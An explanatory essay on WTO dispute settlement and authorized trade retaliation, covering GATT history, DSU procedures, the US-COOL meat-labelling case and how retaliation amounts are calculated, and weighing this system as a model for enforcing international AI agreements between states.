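# WTO dispute settlement and authorized retaliation as a model for enforcing AI rules

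## What is WTO dispute settlement, and why consider it for AI rules?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental body in Geneva that administers the trade rules its members negotiate. It began work on 1 January 1995 and has more than 160 members, including the United States, China and the European Union. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a case. If it wins and the loser does not change its conduct, it can ask the membership for permission to retaliate up to a calculated amount, for instance by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Few other international bodies offer states a similar remedy.

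Only governments can bring or answer a case, so a chip maker that loses foreign sales to an unlawful quota has to persuade its own government to sue. The WTO also cannot force a government to comply with a ruling. Turava (2026) explains in *Legal Effects and Enforcement Limits of the WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* that authorized retaliation does not compel the losing state to withdraw its measure. It lets the winner put economic pressure on the loser, which may decide to endure the pressure and keep the measure.

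### What members promise one another

The basic unit of trade law is the concession, a trade commitment that one member has made to others. Most concessions on goods are tariff ceilings. In 1947, for example, the United States promised Australia that it would cut its duty on a limited quantity of butter from 14 cents a pound to 7, as Australia's delegate recalled in the GATT's *Summary Record of the Tenth Meeting* (1952). The main value of such a concession, according to a 1990 panel cited in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, is the assurance that imports will be able to compete better on price. The concession does not guarantee that any imports will be sold.

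Four obligations protect that assurance. First, a member may not charge more than its tariff ceiling. Second, under most-favoured-nation treatment, it must give every member's product the best terms it gives the like product of any country. Australia therefore also had an interest in the concessions on cheese and dried milk that the United States had made to other countries.

National treatment requires internal taxes and regulations to treat imports no less favourably than domestic products once the imports have entered the market. A well-known case concerned Section 337, a US procedure against imports suspected of infringing US patents. Raghavan (1989) reported in *U.S. Again Blocks Panel Ruling on Section 337 Proceedings* that a panel found the procedure breached this duty.

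The last of the four is the ban on quantitative restrictions, which covers quotas and outright prohibitions on both imports and exports. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation* (1973), the drafters banned non-tariff barriers as far as they then thought possible, so that tariffs would be the only legitimate form of protection. A low tariff is useless to exporters if the importing country blocks their goods. Five years after the concession on butter, Australia had not sold any butter to the United States, because a later American law kept all foreign butter out.

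All four duties have exceptions, including the security exception for measures that protect a state's essential security interests.

These rules come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governs goods. Two other agreements matter for AI. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) extends trade rules to services, though a member owes national treatment only in the sectors it has listed. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) sets minimum standards for patents, copyright and other intellectual property. An AI chip is clearly a good. Paid access to a model that runs in a foreign data centre looks more like a service. A dispute over copyright in training data would fall under TRIPS, if any WTO agreement covered it.

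A complaining state has to claim nullification or impairment, the loss of a benefit it was entitled to expect under one of these agreements. A breach creates a presumption of such a loss, but a state can also bring a non-violation complaint over a loss that involved no breach. In an early example, Australia had subsidized two competing fertilizers since the war and then withdrew the subsidy from the one Chile exported. A working party found in 1950 that Australia had broken no rule. It also found that Australia had impaired the duty-free entry it had granted Chile's fertilizer, because Chile had good reason, when it negotiated that concession, to expect that the two subsidies would continue together. In such a case the respondent need not withdraw its lawful measure, though it may face retaliation if it offers nothing in return.

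### Who decides a dispute

The Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), one of the agreements that created the WTO, sets out the procedure. If talks between the two governments fail, a panel of three (sometimes five) experts hears the case and writes a report. The Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members, is meant to hear appeals from either side on points of law, but it has been unable to do so since December 2019. Both report to the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), a meeting of all WTO members, which sets up panels, adopts their reports, monitors compliance and authorizes retaliation. A panel report becomes binding only when the DSB adopts it.

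Governments have used the system heavily. Ala'i (2026), in *WTO Dispute Settlement*, counts 631 requests for consultations from 1995 to the end of 2024, which led to 376 panels and 297 panel reports. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states on any subject, opened 201 cases between 1947 and September 2025. Counting requests overstates the difference somewhat, because a request is only an invitation to talk, but the number of WTO panels is still nearly twice the number of ICJ cases.

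### From the veto to reverse consensus

The WTO inherited most of this from the GATT, which began in 1948 as a provisional treaty and governed world trade for almost half a century. The treaty had no court, but its Article XXIII allowed a state to take a complaint to the "Contracting Parties", all the signatories acting together. They could make recommendations and, if they thought the matter serious enough, authorize the complainant to suspend concessions. Over time they had panels hear the cases, but they still made the final decision themselves by consensus, so the losing party could block it.

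The losers often consented. The WTO's *GATT disputes* (2018) identifies 316 disputes and 136 reports, of which the parties adopted 96. Respondents blocked 28 of the other 40. In June 1989, according to the Geneva news bulletin SUNS (1989), Norway reluctantly let through a ruling against its import restrictions, although opponents had gathered more than 200,000 signatures against it. Two months earlier, the United States had blocked the Section 337 report for the third time. Consent was becoming less common by then, and the parties adopted only 11 of the 27 reports issued from 1990 to 1995. These figures also leave out any complaint that a government never brought because it expected a veto.

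Retaliation needed the same collective decision, and the Contracting Parties authorized it once. The case concerned Section 104 of the US Defense Production Act, which restricted dairy imports. In 1951 the parties found that the law infringed the ban on quantitative restrictions and asked the injured countries to give the United States time to repeal it. A year later Congress had amended the section but not repealed it. On 28 October 1952 the Netherlands asked for permission to limit its imports of American wheat flour in 1953 to 57,000 metric tons, about 15,000 tons a year below the rate at the time.

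Delegates that day raised many of the later arguments about trade retaliation. Denmark's delegate wanted countermeasures to be possible, but described the American law and the response to it as a step towards "legalised economic warfare". Cuba's delegate opposed retaliation and preferred to keep urging repeal. India's delegate warned against giving anyone grounds to say that big and small countries were subject to different laws. According to the GATT record, the American delegate admitted that the law conflicted with GATT rules and said that Washington would not object if other countries withdrew the concessions reasonably necessary to restore the balance.

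A working party of seven countries then considered whether a flour quota was a suitable measure and whether its size was reasonable. It looked at the trade figures but thought a purely statistical test was not enough, so it also considered the damage to Dutch efforts to earn dollars. It settled on a limit of 60,000 tons, a slightly milder cut than the Dutch had proposed. Its chairman said the milder measure was the most likely to get the American restrictions removed. The parties approved the limit on 8 November 1952, with the Netherlands and the United States abstaining.

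The authorization did little to open the American market. GATT minutes record that the parties authorized the same 60,000-ton limit again for 1959, which implies that six years of permission to retaliate had not settled the dispute.

Later requests to retaliate were blocked. In 1988 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, asked to retaliate over an American tax on petroleum that cost it, by its own estimate, $7.24 million a year. The United States refused to consent. In 1992 the United States asked to suspend $1 billion of concessions over European oilseed subsidies, but the chairman could find no consensus.

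When governments could not get authorization to retaliate, they were tempted to do so without it. At a meeting in July 1992, the United States asked for authority to retaliate against Canada over Ontario's treatment of American beer. Canada objected that the request lacked detail and proposed a quick review. Ten days later, the United States imposed a 50 per cent surtax on Ontario beer without authorization, and Canada responded with a 50 per cent surtax on beer that two American companies exported to Ontario. Both surtaxes lasted until the two governments signed a settlement in August 1993.

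The Uruguay Round, the negotiation that created the WTO, dealt with both the veto and unilateral retaliation in a single bargain, which ministers signed in 1994. One part of the bargain was reverse consensus, under which the DSB sets up a panel, adopts a report or authorizes retaliation unless every member, including the winner, opposes the step. Since a winner has no reason to oppose its own victory, approval is close to automatic. The bargain also included the Appellate Body, because governments that could no longer block a mistaken ruling wanted a way to correct it.

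In return, members gave up the right to decide on their own that another member had broken the rules and to punish it. Turava notes that Article 23 of the DSU requires them to settle disputes over WTO law only through the DSU. Other governments were most worried about Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US Trade Representative to retaliate against foreign trade practices. Congress kept the law. The EU challenged it at the WTO and lost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)*.

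The negotiators also tightened the limit on retaliation. The GATT had allowed whatever the parties thought appropriate in the circumstances, but under the DSU, retaliation may not exceed the level of nullification or impairment (the equivalence standard). The negotiators kept the prospective remedy, which aims at a return to compliance and does not make good the harm already done. *Not So Member-Driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) traces this remedy to the GATT era. Almost every later trade agreement has copied it.

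### Why people look to the WTO for AI

Governments have issued many declarations about AI but accepted few binding obligations. An AI commitment is an obligation about AI that a state accepts toward other states, such as a limit on training runs or a duty to test models. Most existing commitments are voluntary. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes the results of the AI summits since 2023 as voluntary, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It names a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights and democracy as the first legally binding AI treaty. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).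 They agreed only to talk, so neither country can enforce anything against the other.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference on existing international bodies as models for AI governance. They and their contributors drew on the International Atomic Energy Agency for inspection, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for scientific assessment, and the WTO for dispute settlement. They treated the WTO as a guide to designing "transparent, impartial, and enforceable dispute resolution mechanisms" for AI, but added that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

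Their brief passage on the WTO is rather generous. They credit the organization with binding arbitration and with efficient, fair and orderly trade, but do not mention retaliation or the loss of the Appellate Body. The passage is weak evidence that the model would work for AI, but it does show that the idea has support among Chinese and Western researchers working together.

The WTO model is worth considering because any serious AI agreement would have to settle who decides whether a state has broken it, and what the others may do about it. If each government decides for itself, a false accusation can do as much damage as a real breach, and the response can grow without limit. Under the WTO, outsiders decide whether there has been a breach, and the response is capped. The system was meant to restrain the injured party from early on. When the Dutch case came up in 1952, a GATT chairman explained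 that the parties required authorization in order to prevent "unnecessary and excessive measures in retaliation".

### Two separate questions

A government could already use the existing trade agreements and panels to challenge another government's AI measures. The complaint might attack a ban on chip exports as a quantitative restriction, or a licensing rule as a breach of national treatment because it burdens foreign AI services more than domestic ones. The panel would decide whether the measure broke a trade duty and whether an exception excused it. It would consider AI safety, if at all, as part of the defence.

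The other question is whether states that write a new agreement on AI should copy the WTO's method of enforcement, in which outsiders rule on a dispute and, if necessary, retaliation follows in proportion to the breach. The WTO's record matters more to this design question than its rules do.

A state could break an AI agreement without breaking trade law, or the reverse. Suppose a treaty capped the size of training runs and one party secretly exceeded the cap. It would not have raised a tariff or discriminated against another country's exports, so a WTO panel would have no breach of trade law to find. Another state might honour every AI commitment and still breach the national treatment rule by testing foreign models more harshly than its own. So the WTO's method of enforcement could suit an AI agreement even if present trade law turned out to be nearly useless for disputes about AI, and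 present trade law could be useful for those disputes even if the method did not suit an AI agreement.

If a WTO member raised a tariff above its promised ceiling to punish another member for breaking an AI agreement, it would need to justify the tariff under WTO law.

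## How does a complaint become authorized retaliation?

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU) sets a time limit for nearly every step between a complaint and authorized retaliation. If each step took the full time allowed, a country that won a dispute with one appeal would wait about two and a half years from its first complaint to learn how much it could retaliate. Canada and Mexico waited seven years in their dispute with the United States over meat labels.

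### From consultations to a ruling

The complainant begins by asking the other government for consultations under Article 4. The respondent has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin the talks, which are confidential. If the talks do not settle the dispute within 60 days of the request, the complainant can ask for a panel. In urgent cases, such as those over perishable goods, it can do so after 20 days. Ala'i counts 12 new requests for consultations in 2025, six of them against the United States.

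Under Article 6, the DSB must set up the panel by the second meeting that has the request on its agenda, so a respondent can delay the panel only once, by a few weeks. The WTO's secretariat proposes the panellists, who may not be citizens of either side unless both agree. If the two governments cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them.

The panel hears both sides and shows them a draft of its findings for comment. Under Article 12, the panel has six months from its composition to send the final report to the parties, and at most nine months from its establishment to circulate it to all members. The DSB then adopts the report within 60 days unless a party appeals.

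By the end of 2024, according to Ala'i, parties had appealed 195 panel reports, about two-thirds of the total. Under Article 17, three members of the Appellate Body hear each appeal and may uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal conclusions. They have 60 days, or at most 90, to issue a report, and the DSB adopts it within another 30. The Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals, so filing one now stops the case.

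A ruling against a measure recommends that the respondent bring the measure into line with the agreement. Panels may suggest how, but their suggestions are not binding. As Matsushita, Schoenbaum and colleagues (2015) explain in *Enforcement of WTO Obligations*, a government with several lawful ways to comply may choose among them. That freedom often leads to a second dispute, because a government can change its law slightly and announce that it has complied.

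### Time to comply

The loser has 30 days after adoption to tell the DSB what it intends to do. If it cannot comply at once, Article 21.3 allows it a "reasonable period of time". The DSB can approve a period that the loser proposes, or the two sides can agree on one within 45 days. If neither happens, an arbitrator sets the period within 90 days of adoption, normally no longer than 15 months. Arbitrators decide when the loser must comply but have declined to advise on how, according to *Implementation and Enforcement* (Kessie 2003), a training module for the UN's trade and development body.

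Six months after the start of this period, compliance goes on the DSB's agenda and stays there until the two sides resolve the issue. The losing side has to file a written progress report before each meeting. Kessie found these reports bland and uninformative.

If the loser adopts a new measure and the winner thinks it is still unlawful, a compliance panel rules on the measure under Article 21.5. The original panellists serve again where possible, and they have 90 days to decide.

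### Compensation, then retaliation

A loser that has not complied by the deadline must negotiate compensation if the winner asks for it. Compensation normally means lower trade barriers on other products, and it lasts only until the loser complies. It is voluntary, so the loser can negotiate without offering anything acceptable. Kessie points out that compensation must also respect most-favoured-nation treatment, which means the loser must give the same terms to every WTO member. The winner's competitors then benefit too, and the loser may give away much more than the winner lost. In January 2002, Australia complained in the DSB that the United States and the European Communities had arranged a deal that appeared to benefit only the Europeans.

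If the two sides have not agreed within 20 days after the compliance period ends, the winner can ask the DSB under Article 22.2 for permission to retaliate. Reverse consensus applies again, and the DSB must grant the request within 30 days of the end of the period. If the loser objects to the amount, the matter goes to an arbitrator under Article 22.6, usually the original panel, who estimates the harm and must decide within 60 days of the end of the period. The winner may not retaliate during the arbitration. Neither side can appeal the award, and the DSB authorizes retaliation up to the amount the arbitrator set when the winner asks.

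This timetable has a gap that trade lawyers call the sequencing problem: neither Article 21.5 nor Article 22 settles whether the compliance panel or the retaliation request comes first. Suppose the loser changes its law on the last day of the compliance period and declares the matter closed, but the winner thinks the new law is as bad as the old one. A compliance panel may take 90 days to decide who is right, but the DSB's deadline for authorizing retaliation falls after only 30 days. If the winner waits for the panel, the loser can argue that the time for automatic approval has passed. If the winner goes ahead without a ruling, it is deciding for itself that the loser is still in breach, which Article 23 forbids.

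The issue became pressing in a dispute over the European Communities' import rules for bananas. After losing the case, the Europeans adopted new rules. The United States considered those unlawful too and claimed the right to retaliate without waiting for a compliance panel. The European delegate warned the DSB that it might face "a highly political dispute in January 1999". The two sides eventually let the compliance and retaliation procedures run at the same time.

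Since then, as Kessie describes, the parties to a dispute have usually signed an agreement on the order of the two procedures. In some cases they start both and suspend the request to retaliate until the compliance panel has reported. In others the compliance panel goes first, and the loser promises not to object later that the 30 days have run out. Canada and the United States signed such an agreement over softwood lumber in May 2005, which the WTO circulated as *Understanding between Canada and the United States* (2005).

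These agreements have worked, but each one needs the losing state's consent. The same problem would arise under an AI agreement whenever a state claimed to have stopped a forbidden activity. The drafters would need to decide in advance who checks the claim and whether other states have to wait for the answer before they act.

### Who chooses the targets, and when retaliation ends

The winning government chooses which products to retaliate against. Under Article 22.7, the arbitrator can review the total amount of retaliation but not the choice of products. The winner should normally retaliate in the same sector as the breach, but Article 22.3 treats all goods as one sector. A government whose farmers have lost cattle sales can therefore put a tariff on machinery. It needs further justification only to retaliate against something other than goods, such as services or patents.

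This freedom lets the winner apply political pressure while staying under the cap. A small extra tariff on everything would mildly annoy thousands of exporters, but a 100 per cent tariff on a few products may shut the exporters of those products out of the market. That gives them a strong reason to lobby their own legislature against a law that may never have benefited them. It makes sense for the winner to pick industries with political influence in the losing country and to publish the list early, since the threat can work before anyone pays a tariff.

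Tijmes finds in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations* that WTO adjudicators treat compliance as the general purpose of retaliation. When they set the level of retaliation, however, they have generally given more weight to restoring the balance of concessions between the two sides. The amount may therefore be too small to make the losing country comply, which makes the choice of which products to target more important.

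Under Article 22.8 of the DSU, retaliation must stop when the loser removes the unlawful measure or otherwise remedies the winner's loss, or when the two sides settle. The DSU sets no expiry date, so retaliation can last as long as the breach does.

### US–COOL, 2008 to 2015

American farm laws of 2002 and 2008 required country-of-origin labelling (COOL) for meat and some other foods. Only meat from animals born, raised and slaughtered in the United States could carry the plain US label. American meatpackers slaughtered many cattle and hogs from Canada and Mexico, so they had to keep the foreign animals apart and track where each had lived. The cheapest solution was to stop buying them. Canadian ranchers estimated that they were losing C$90 on each animal they sold for slaughter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute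 on Meat Labeling*.

Both governments asked for consultations in December 2008. The US Trade Representative's *Certain Country of Origin Labeling (COOL) Requirements (Mexico)* dates Mexico's request to the 17th. The DSB set up a panel on 19 November 2009, and two years later the panel found that the labels discriminated against foreign livestock. The United States appealed in March 2012, and the Appellate Body upheld that finding in June. According to the WTO's case summary *US – COOL* (2021), the Appellate Body objected that ranchers and packers had to record far more information than reached customers. The DSB adopted the ruling on 23 July 2012.

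The United States wanted 18 months to comply, while Mexico proposed eight and Canada six. An arbitrator allowed 10, which ended on 23 May 2013. That day, the US Department of Agriculture responded to the Appellate Body's objection with a new rule. It chose to pass more information on to customers rather than collect less. Labels now had to state where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and packers could no longer use one label for meat of different origins mixed in a day's production. This made foreign animals even harder to handle. That October, Tyson Foods stopped buying Canadian cattle that were ready for slaughter.

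Canada had responded in June 2013 by publishing a draft list of targets for comment. The list covered 38 tariff categories, mostly food and farm products with a few manufactured goods. According to Mondaq (2015), Canada planned tariffs of 100 per cent. Mexico published no list, but pointed to the goods it had targeted in an earlier dispute with the United States over trucking. On 10 June the three governments told the DSB they had agreed on the order of the next steps, and in September the compliance panel began work.

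It ruled against the new labels in October 2014, partly because the rule exempted so much meat. Restaurants and processed foods did not need labels, so only about 30 per cent of American beef and 11 per cent of pork would carry one. The United States appealed again and lost again on 18 May 2015.

On 4 June, Canada asked to impose retaliation worth C$3.068 billion a year and Mexico US$653.5 million, which Mexico soon raised to $713 million. The United States estimated the combined damage at about $91 million. The arbitrator issued the award on 7 December. The National Provisioner, a meat-industry publication, reported the limits as C$1,054.729 million a year for Canada (about US$781 million) and US$227.758 million for Mexico. Together, the limits were about a third of what the two countries had requested and 11 times the American estimate.

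Most stages had taken longer than the DSU allows.

| Stage | Limit in the DSU | Time taken in US–COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, from establishment to circulated report | 9 months | 24 months |
| First appeal | 90 days | 98 days |
| Arbitration to set the compliance period | 90 days from adoption | 134 days |
| Compliance period | 15 months as a guideline | 10 months |
| Compliance panel | 90 days | 390 days |
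| Second appeal | 90 days | 171 days |
| Arbitration on the amount | 60 days from the end of the compliance period | 186 days from the request to retaliate |

On 18 December 2015, 11 days after the award, Congress used a large spending bill to repeal the labeling requirements for beef and pork. The Congressional Research Service describes the repeal as a response to the award. The repeal's scope supports that reading, because Congress kept the requirements for chicken and lamb, which Canada and Mexico had not challenged.

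The threat of retaliation had influenced American politics for years. By November 2011, the main associations of cattle and pork producers were pressing for a change in the law to avoid tariffs on American farm goods. More than 100 business groups later formed a coalition against the unlawful labels. But the law also had powerful opponents with other objections. Meatpackers had always complained about the cost, and in May 2015 the Department of Agriculture reported that the labels would cause producers losses unless demand for meat rose. The House of Representatives voted 300 to 131 for repeal that June, six months before the award.

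The Senate was less willing. One bill there would have replaced the labels with a voluntary US label, which Canada's agriculture minister said would "guarantee Canadian retaliation". A compliance panel could have ruled on the voluntary label, but American exporters might have faced the new tariffs in the meantime. The final law left out the voluntary label. Much of the US industry already wanted the labels gone, so the award seems to have determined when they were repealed and prevented a compromise.

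On 21 December, three days after the repeal, the DSB authorized Canada and Mexico to retaliate. Both countries had asked for this despite the repeal and meant to keep the authorization until they were sure their livestock could enter the American market freely. The Department of Agriculture removed beef and pork from its labelling rules on 2 March 2016. Canadian and Mexican ranchers received nothing for the sales they had lost since 2008.

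## How is the amount of retaliation calculated?

Under the equivalence standard in Article 22.4 of the DSU, the level of retaliation must be equivalent to the level of nullification or impairment. The treaty doesn't define either level or specify a unit of measurement, so arbitrators have had to choose a unit themselves.

The country that wins a dispute usually cannot copy the unlawful measure. If a country puts an illegal tariff on bananas, a banana exporter gains nothing by taxing bananas in return, because the other country does not sell any. The retaliation and the violation therefore have to be compared using a common metric. Spamann (2006), in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, suggests that the value of trade, the change in economic welfare or the customs revenue collected could each have been used.

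In April 1999, the arbitrators in the banana dispute between the United States and the European Communities issued the first award of this kind. They used the value of trade as their measure and declined to look at companies' costs and profits. They reasoned that harm and retaliation must be measured on the same basis, and that the basis for retaliation is the gross value of imports. Spamann calls this a non sequitur, since they never explained why retaliation had to be measured that way. Later arbitrators mostly followed them without further argument.

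Arbitrators count only direct trade between the country that broke the rules and the country that complained. Suppose a country's illegal quota on shirts from Bangladesh also hurts American farmers who sell cotton to the Bangladeshi shirtmakers. Bangladesh can claim for the lost shirt sales, but the United States cannot claim for the lost cotton sales.

### Imagining that the loser had complied

Arbitrators calculate the value of lost trade by comparing actual trade with a counterfactual, an estimate of what trade would have been if the losing party had complied by the deadline. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2019), a filing by the US Trade Representative in a dispute with China, describes this difference as the level of nullification or impairment.

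The loser may choose among lawful ways to comply, so more than one counterfactual is often possible. The winner proposes a counterfactual, and the loser has to show what is wrong with it. If neither side's version persuades the arbitrators, they construct their own. It has to assume a plausible or reasonable way of complying, but not necessarily the most likely one. They usually assume that the loser repealed the measure. They never award more than the winner asked for.

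An invented example shows how much this choice can affect the amount of retaliation. Country A sold $500 million of batteries a year to country B, a quarter of B's $2 billion market. B then imposed an unlawful 40 per cent duty, and A's sales fell to $200 million. By the end of B's compliance period, its battery market had grown to $3 billion, but A's sales were still only $200 million.

| How B might have complied | What A would now sell | Lost trade |
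|---|---|---|
| Repeal the duty, and A's sales return to their old level | $500 million | $300 million |
| Repeal the duty, and A regains its old share of the larger market | $750 million | $550 million |
| Cut the duty to a lawful 10 per cent, and A regains a fifth of the market | $600 million | $400 million |
| Replace the duty with a lawful safety standard that keeps out just as many batteries | $200 million | nothing |

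All four rows describe the same breach. The first two differ only in their economic assumptions, while the last two depend on what B could lawfully have done instead.

Suppose the arbitrators choose the third row. A may then pick $400 million of imports from B and put a 100 per cent tariff on them. The $400 million on A's side is trade that the breach prevented, whereas the $400 million on B's side is the value of the goods that A taxes, some of which may still sell despite the tariff. Spamann argues that arbitrators have equated two differently defined amounts and called the result a balance.

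### Formulas instead of sums

Some breaches cause harm that varies from year to year or has not yet happened. Arbitrators have dealt with these by setting a formula.

The US Anti-Dumping Act of 1916 allowed American companies to sue importers for dumping (selling goods abroad for less than at home) and collect three times their losses. After the United States lost a WTO case over the law and kept it, the European Communities asked for permission to adopt a similar law against American goods. The arbitrators ruled in February 2004 that any such law needed a monetary limit, because identical wording could have very different effects on the two sides. They capped retaliation at the amount European companies had to pay under final court judgments and settlements, rather than at a fixed figure, so Europe could not retaliate if no European company lost or settled a case.

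This cap was easy to verify, but it left out trade that the threat of a lawsuit had discouraged. It was also hard to reconcile with the earlier awards, which counted lost sales rather than damages payments. Spamann complains that the arbitrators insisted on measuring "trade or economic effects" without explaining when each kind mattered.

A second formula came from the dispute over the Byrd Amendment, an American law passed in 2000. The law gave the money from anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties to the American companies that had supported the complaints, so the duties on foreign producers' goods went to their competitors. Eight WTO members, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Canada, asked to retaliate.

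Europe argued that the harm equaled the amount of the payments. The arbitrators disagreed in August 2004, reasoning that a payment is the violation and the harm is its result. They used an economic model to estimate that each dollar of payments displaced 72 cents of trade. Each country could therefore retaliate every year up to 0.72 times the latest annual payments that came from duties on its own goods. If the United States paid out $50 million from duties on Japanese goods, Japan could retaliate against up to $36 million of American goods. Spamann doubts that the line between payment and harm is so clear, and asks why the two amounts could not sometimes be equal.

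Under a formula of this kind, the permitted retaliation shrinks if the losing party shrinks the unlawful programme. But the losing party has to know the formula before it can decide whether to object. None of the eight requests in the Byrd case specified a sum. *The Proposed Level of DSU Article 22 Suspension*, a commentary on such requests, argues that the winning party should supply either an amount or a detailed formula at some point in the process, ideally in the request itself.

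### Economic models

In US–Washing Machines, the unlawful measure was a set of American anti-dumping duties on South Korean washing machines. The US Department of Commerce had calculated the duties using zeroing, a method that ignores sales at prices too high to count as dumping and so overstates the average amount of dumping. Korea wanted the arbitrators to assume that the duties had never existed, and estimated its loss at $711 million a year.

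The arbitrators refused to assume that Korea would escape duties altogether, because the ruling had condemned only the method of calculation. They found that the US Commerce Department's files contained an alternative calculation that did not use zeroing. It lowered the duty on Samsung from 9.29 per cent to zero and reduced the 13.02 per cent duty on LG by an amount redacted from the public version of the award.

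They then had to estimate how many washing machines Korea would have sold under those lower duties. The United States proposed an Armington model, which treats products from different countries as imperfect substitutes. When a duty raises the price of Korean machines, some customers switch to American or Mexican ones, and the model estimates how many. According to the award, the model's inputs include the size of the market, the amount of imports and the elasticities of supply, demand and substitution. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity, such as sales, for each 1 per cent change in another, such as price.

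The United States wanted to start the calculation from Korea's actual sales in 2017, after years of unlawful duties. That would reward severe breaches. If a duty has cut imports from $400 million to $1 million, the calculated loss is only $49 million even if the model predicts a fiftyfold recovery. Korea wanted to start from its market share before the duties, which would have attributed every later change in the market to the duties.

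The arbitrators combined the two approaches. They first simulated the effect of the unlawful duties on the pre-duty market and applied the resulting market shares to the total American market of 2017. Then they replaced the unlawful duties with the lawful ones and ran the model again. The loss was the difference between the two simulations, so the calculation did not use Korea's actual sales in 2017.

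The arbitrators authorized far less than Korea requested. The annual amounts were $74.4 million for the anti-dumping duties and $10.41 million for separate anti-subsidy duties, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Korea had also asked for a formula to cover "exports from Korea other than washing machines", as quoted by the Third World Network, a research group based in Malaysia. The arbitrators provided one for future cases, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WTO awards S.Korea US$85 million against US over washing machine tariffs* (2019).

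The United States never adopted the duties that the arbitrators had imagined. It ended its existing duties after LG and Samsung decided to build large factories in the country.

Nine months later, in November 2019, arbitrators used the same two-step model for US–Anti-Dumping Methodologies, a much larger dispute with China over 25 sets of duties. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the arbitrators ran the model separately for each set and compared the simulated value of Chinese imports in 2017 with and without the unlawful methods. China had asked to retaliate by $7.043 billion a year, and the arbitrators allowed $3.579 billion.

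Much of that sum depended on a presumption that the US Department of Commerce applied to Chinese companies. The department treated them as parts of a single state-controlled company unless they could prove their independence, and put one high duty on all those that could not. The United States argued that many of these companies had failed to cooperate with its investigations and would have faced the high duty anyway. The arbitrators replied that the United States had never examined whether each company had cooperated. They also doubted that the lower rate for independent companies was always lawful. Since the United States had not calculated any other rate for these companies, the arbitrators settled on a rate of zero.

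In *United States – Certain Methodologies and Their Application to Anti-Dumping Proceedings involving China*, McDaniel and Vermulst (2020) think the reasons for a zero duty were weak. They object that the arbitrators in effect retried the case by relying on possible violations that the original panel had not ruled on. A majority of the arbitrators had defended this by arguing that a scenario cannot count as compliance if it breaks another WTO rule. That is logical, but it means that a government can face retaliation for a violation that no panel has found, and cannot appeal the award.

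Countries can also disagree on the amount when they agree on a model. In a later dispute between the same two countries, China and the United States both accepted a two-step Armington model. The Third World Network reported that China calculated $788.75 million and the United States calculated $106 million. The arbitrators set the limit at $645.121 million.

### Different standards for subsidies

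The WTO's subsidies agreement has its own rules on retaliation, which it calls countermeasures, in place of the equivalence standard. The agreement prohibits export subsidies and subsidies that depend on the use of domestic goods. A member that wins a dispute over one of these may take "appropriate" countermeasures, and a footnote adds only that they should not be disproportionate. Other subsidies are unlawful only if they harm another member, and countermeasures against them must be "commensurate with the degree and nature of the adverse effects".

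Arbitrators first read "appropriate" very generously. In US–FSC, the European Communities challenged tax breaks for American companies that exported through foreign sales corporations. In August 2002 the arbitrators allowed Europe to retaliate up to the full value of the subsidy, about $4 billion a year. They did not estimate how much trade Europe had lost, nor did they reduce the sum to account for harm to other countries.

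In Canada–Aircraft II, Canada had given cheap financing to an airline that bought regional jets from Bombardier, and had told the arbitrators that it did not intend to withdraw the subsidy. In February 2003, the arbitrators set the amount of retaliation at about $248 million, which was the value of the subsidy plus 20 per cent to induce Canada to comply.

Critics of the FSC award pointed out that if every injured country could retaliate for the whole subsidy, the combined retaliation would be many times the size of the breach. In *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO*, Grossman and Sykes (2011) see some logic in this criticism and approve of a 2009 award on American cotton subsidies, in which the arbitrators limited Brazil's retaliation to its own share of the damage. For one group of subsidies, the harm to all non-American producers was about $3 billion, and Brazil's share was roughly $150 million.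 The arbitrators also refused to add anything to that amount to induce compliance.

The FSC approach may still be useful for an AI agreement because it measures the size of the breach. A secret training run above a treaty's cap might not reduce other states' exports, in which case a limit based on lost trade would be zero.

The largest award concerned European subsidies to Airbus, which had harmed Boeing. The "commensurate" standard applied because these were not prohibited subsidies. According to the WTO award of October 2019, the adverse effects between 2011 and 2013 came to $7,496.623 million a year. The United States could retaliate up to that amount every year against goods, non-financial services or both. Europe had reserved the right to object to retaliation against services but never did.

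### What became of the Airbus–Boeing truce

Europe had brought a parallel case over American subsidies to Boeing. A year after the Airbus award, it won the right to retaliate against $4 billion of American goods. The United States had put tariffs on European products such as cheese, and Europe responded with tariffs on products including tobacco and spirits, according to Air Freight News. The tariffs on both sides hit companies that had nothing to do with aircraft.

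On 15 June 2021 the two governments suspended these tariffs for five years. USTR (2021) announced that they had also agreed on principles for financing large civil aircraft and intended to do so on market terms. The suspension left both WTO authorizations in place, so either side could bring its tariffs back without a new case.

In July 2026, Air Freight News reported that the two sides had extended the truce indefinitely. According to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026), the European Commission prolonged the suspension of its tariffs from 11 July because the United States had not reimposed its own. The Commission can review that decision.

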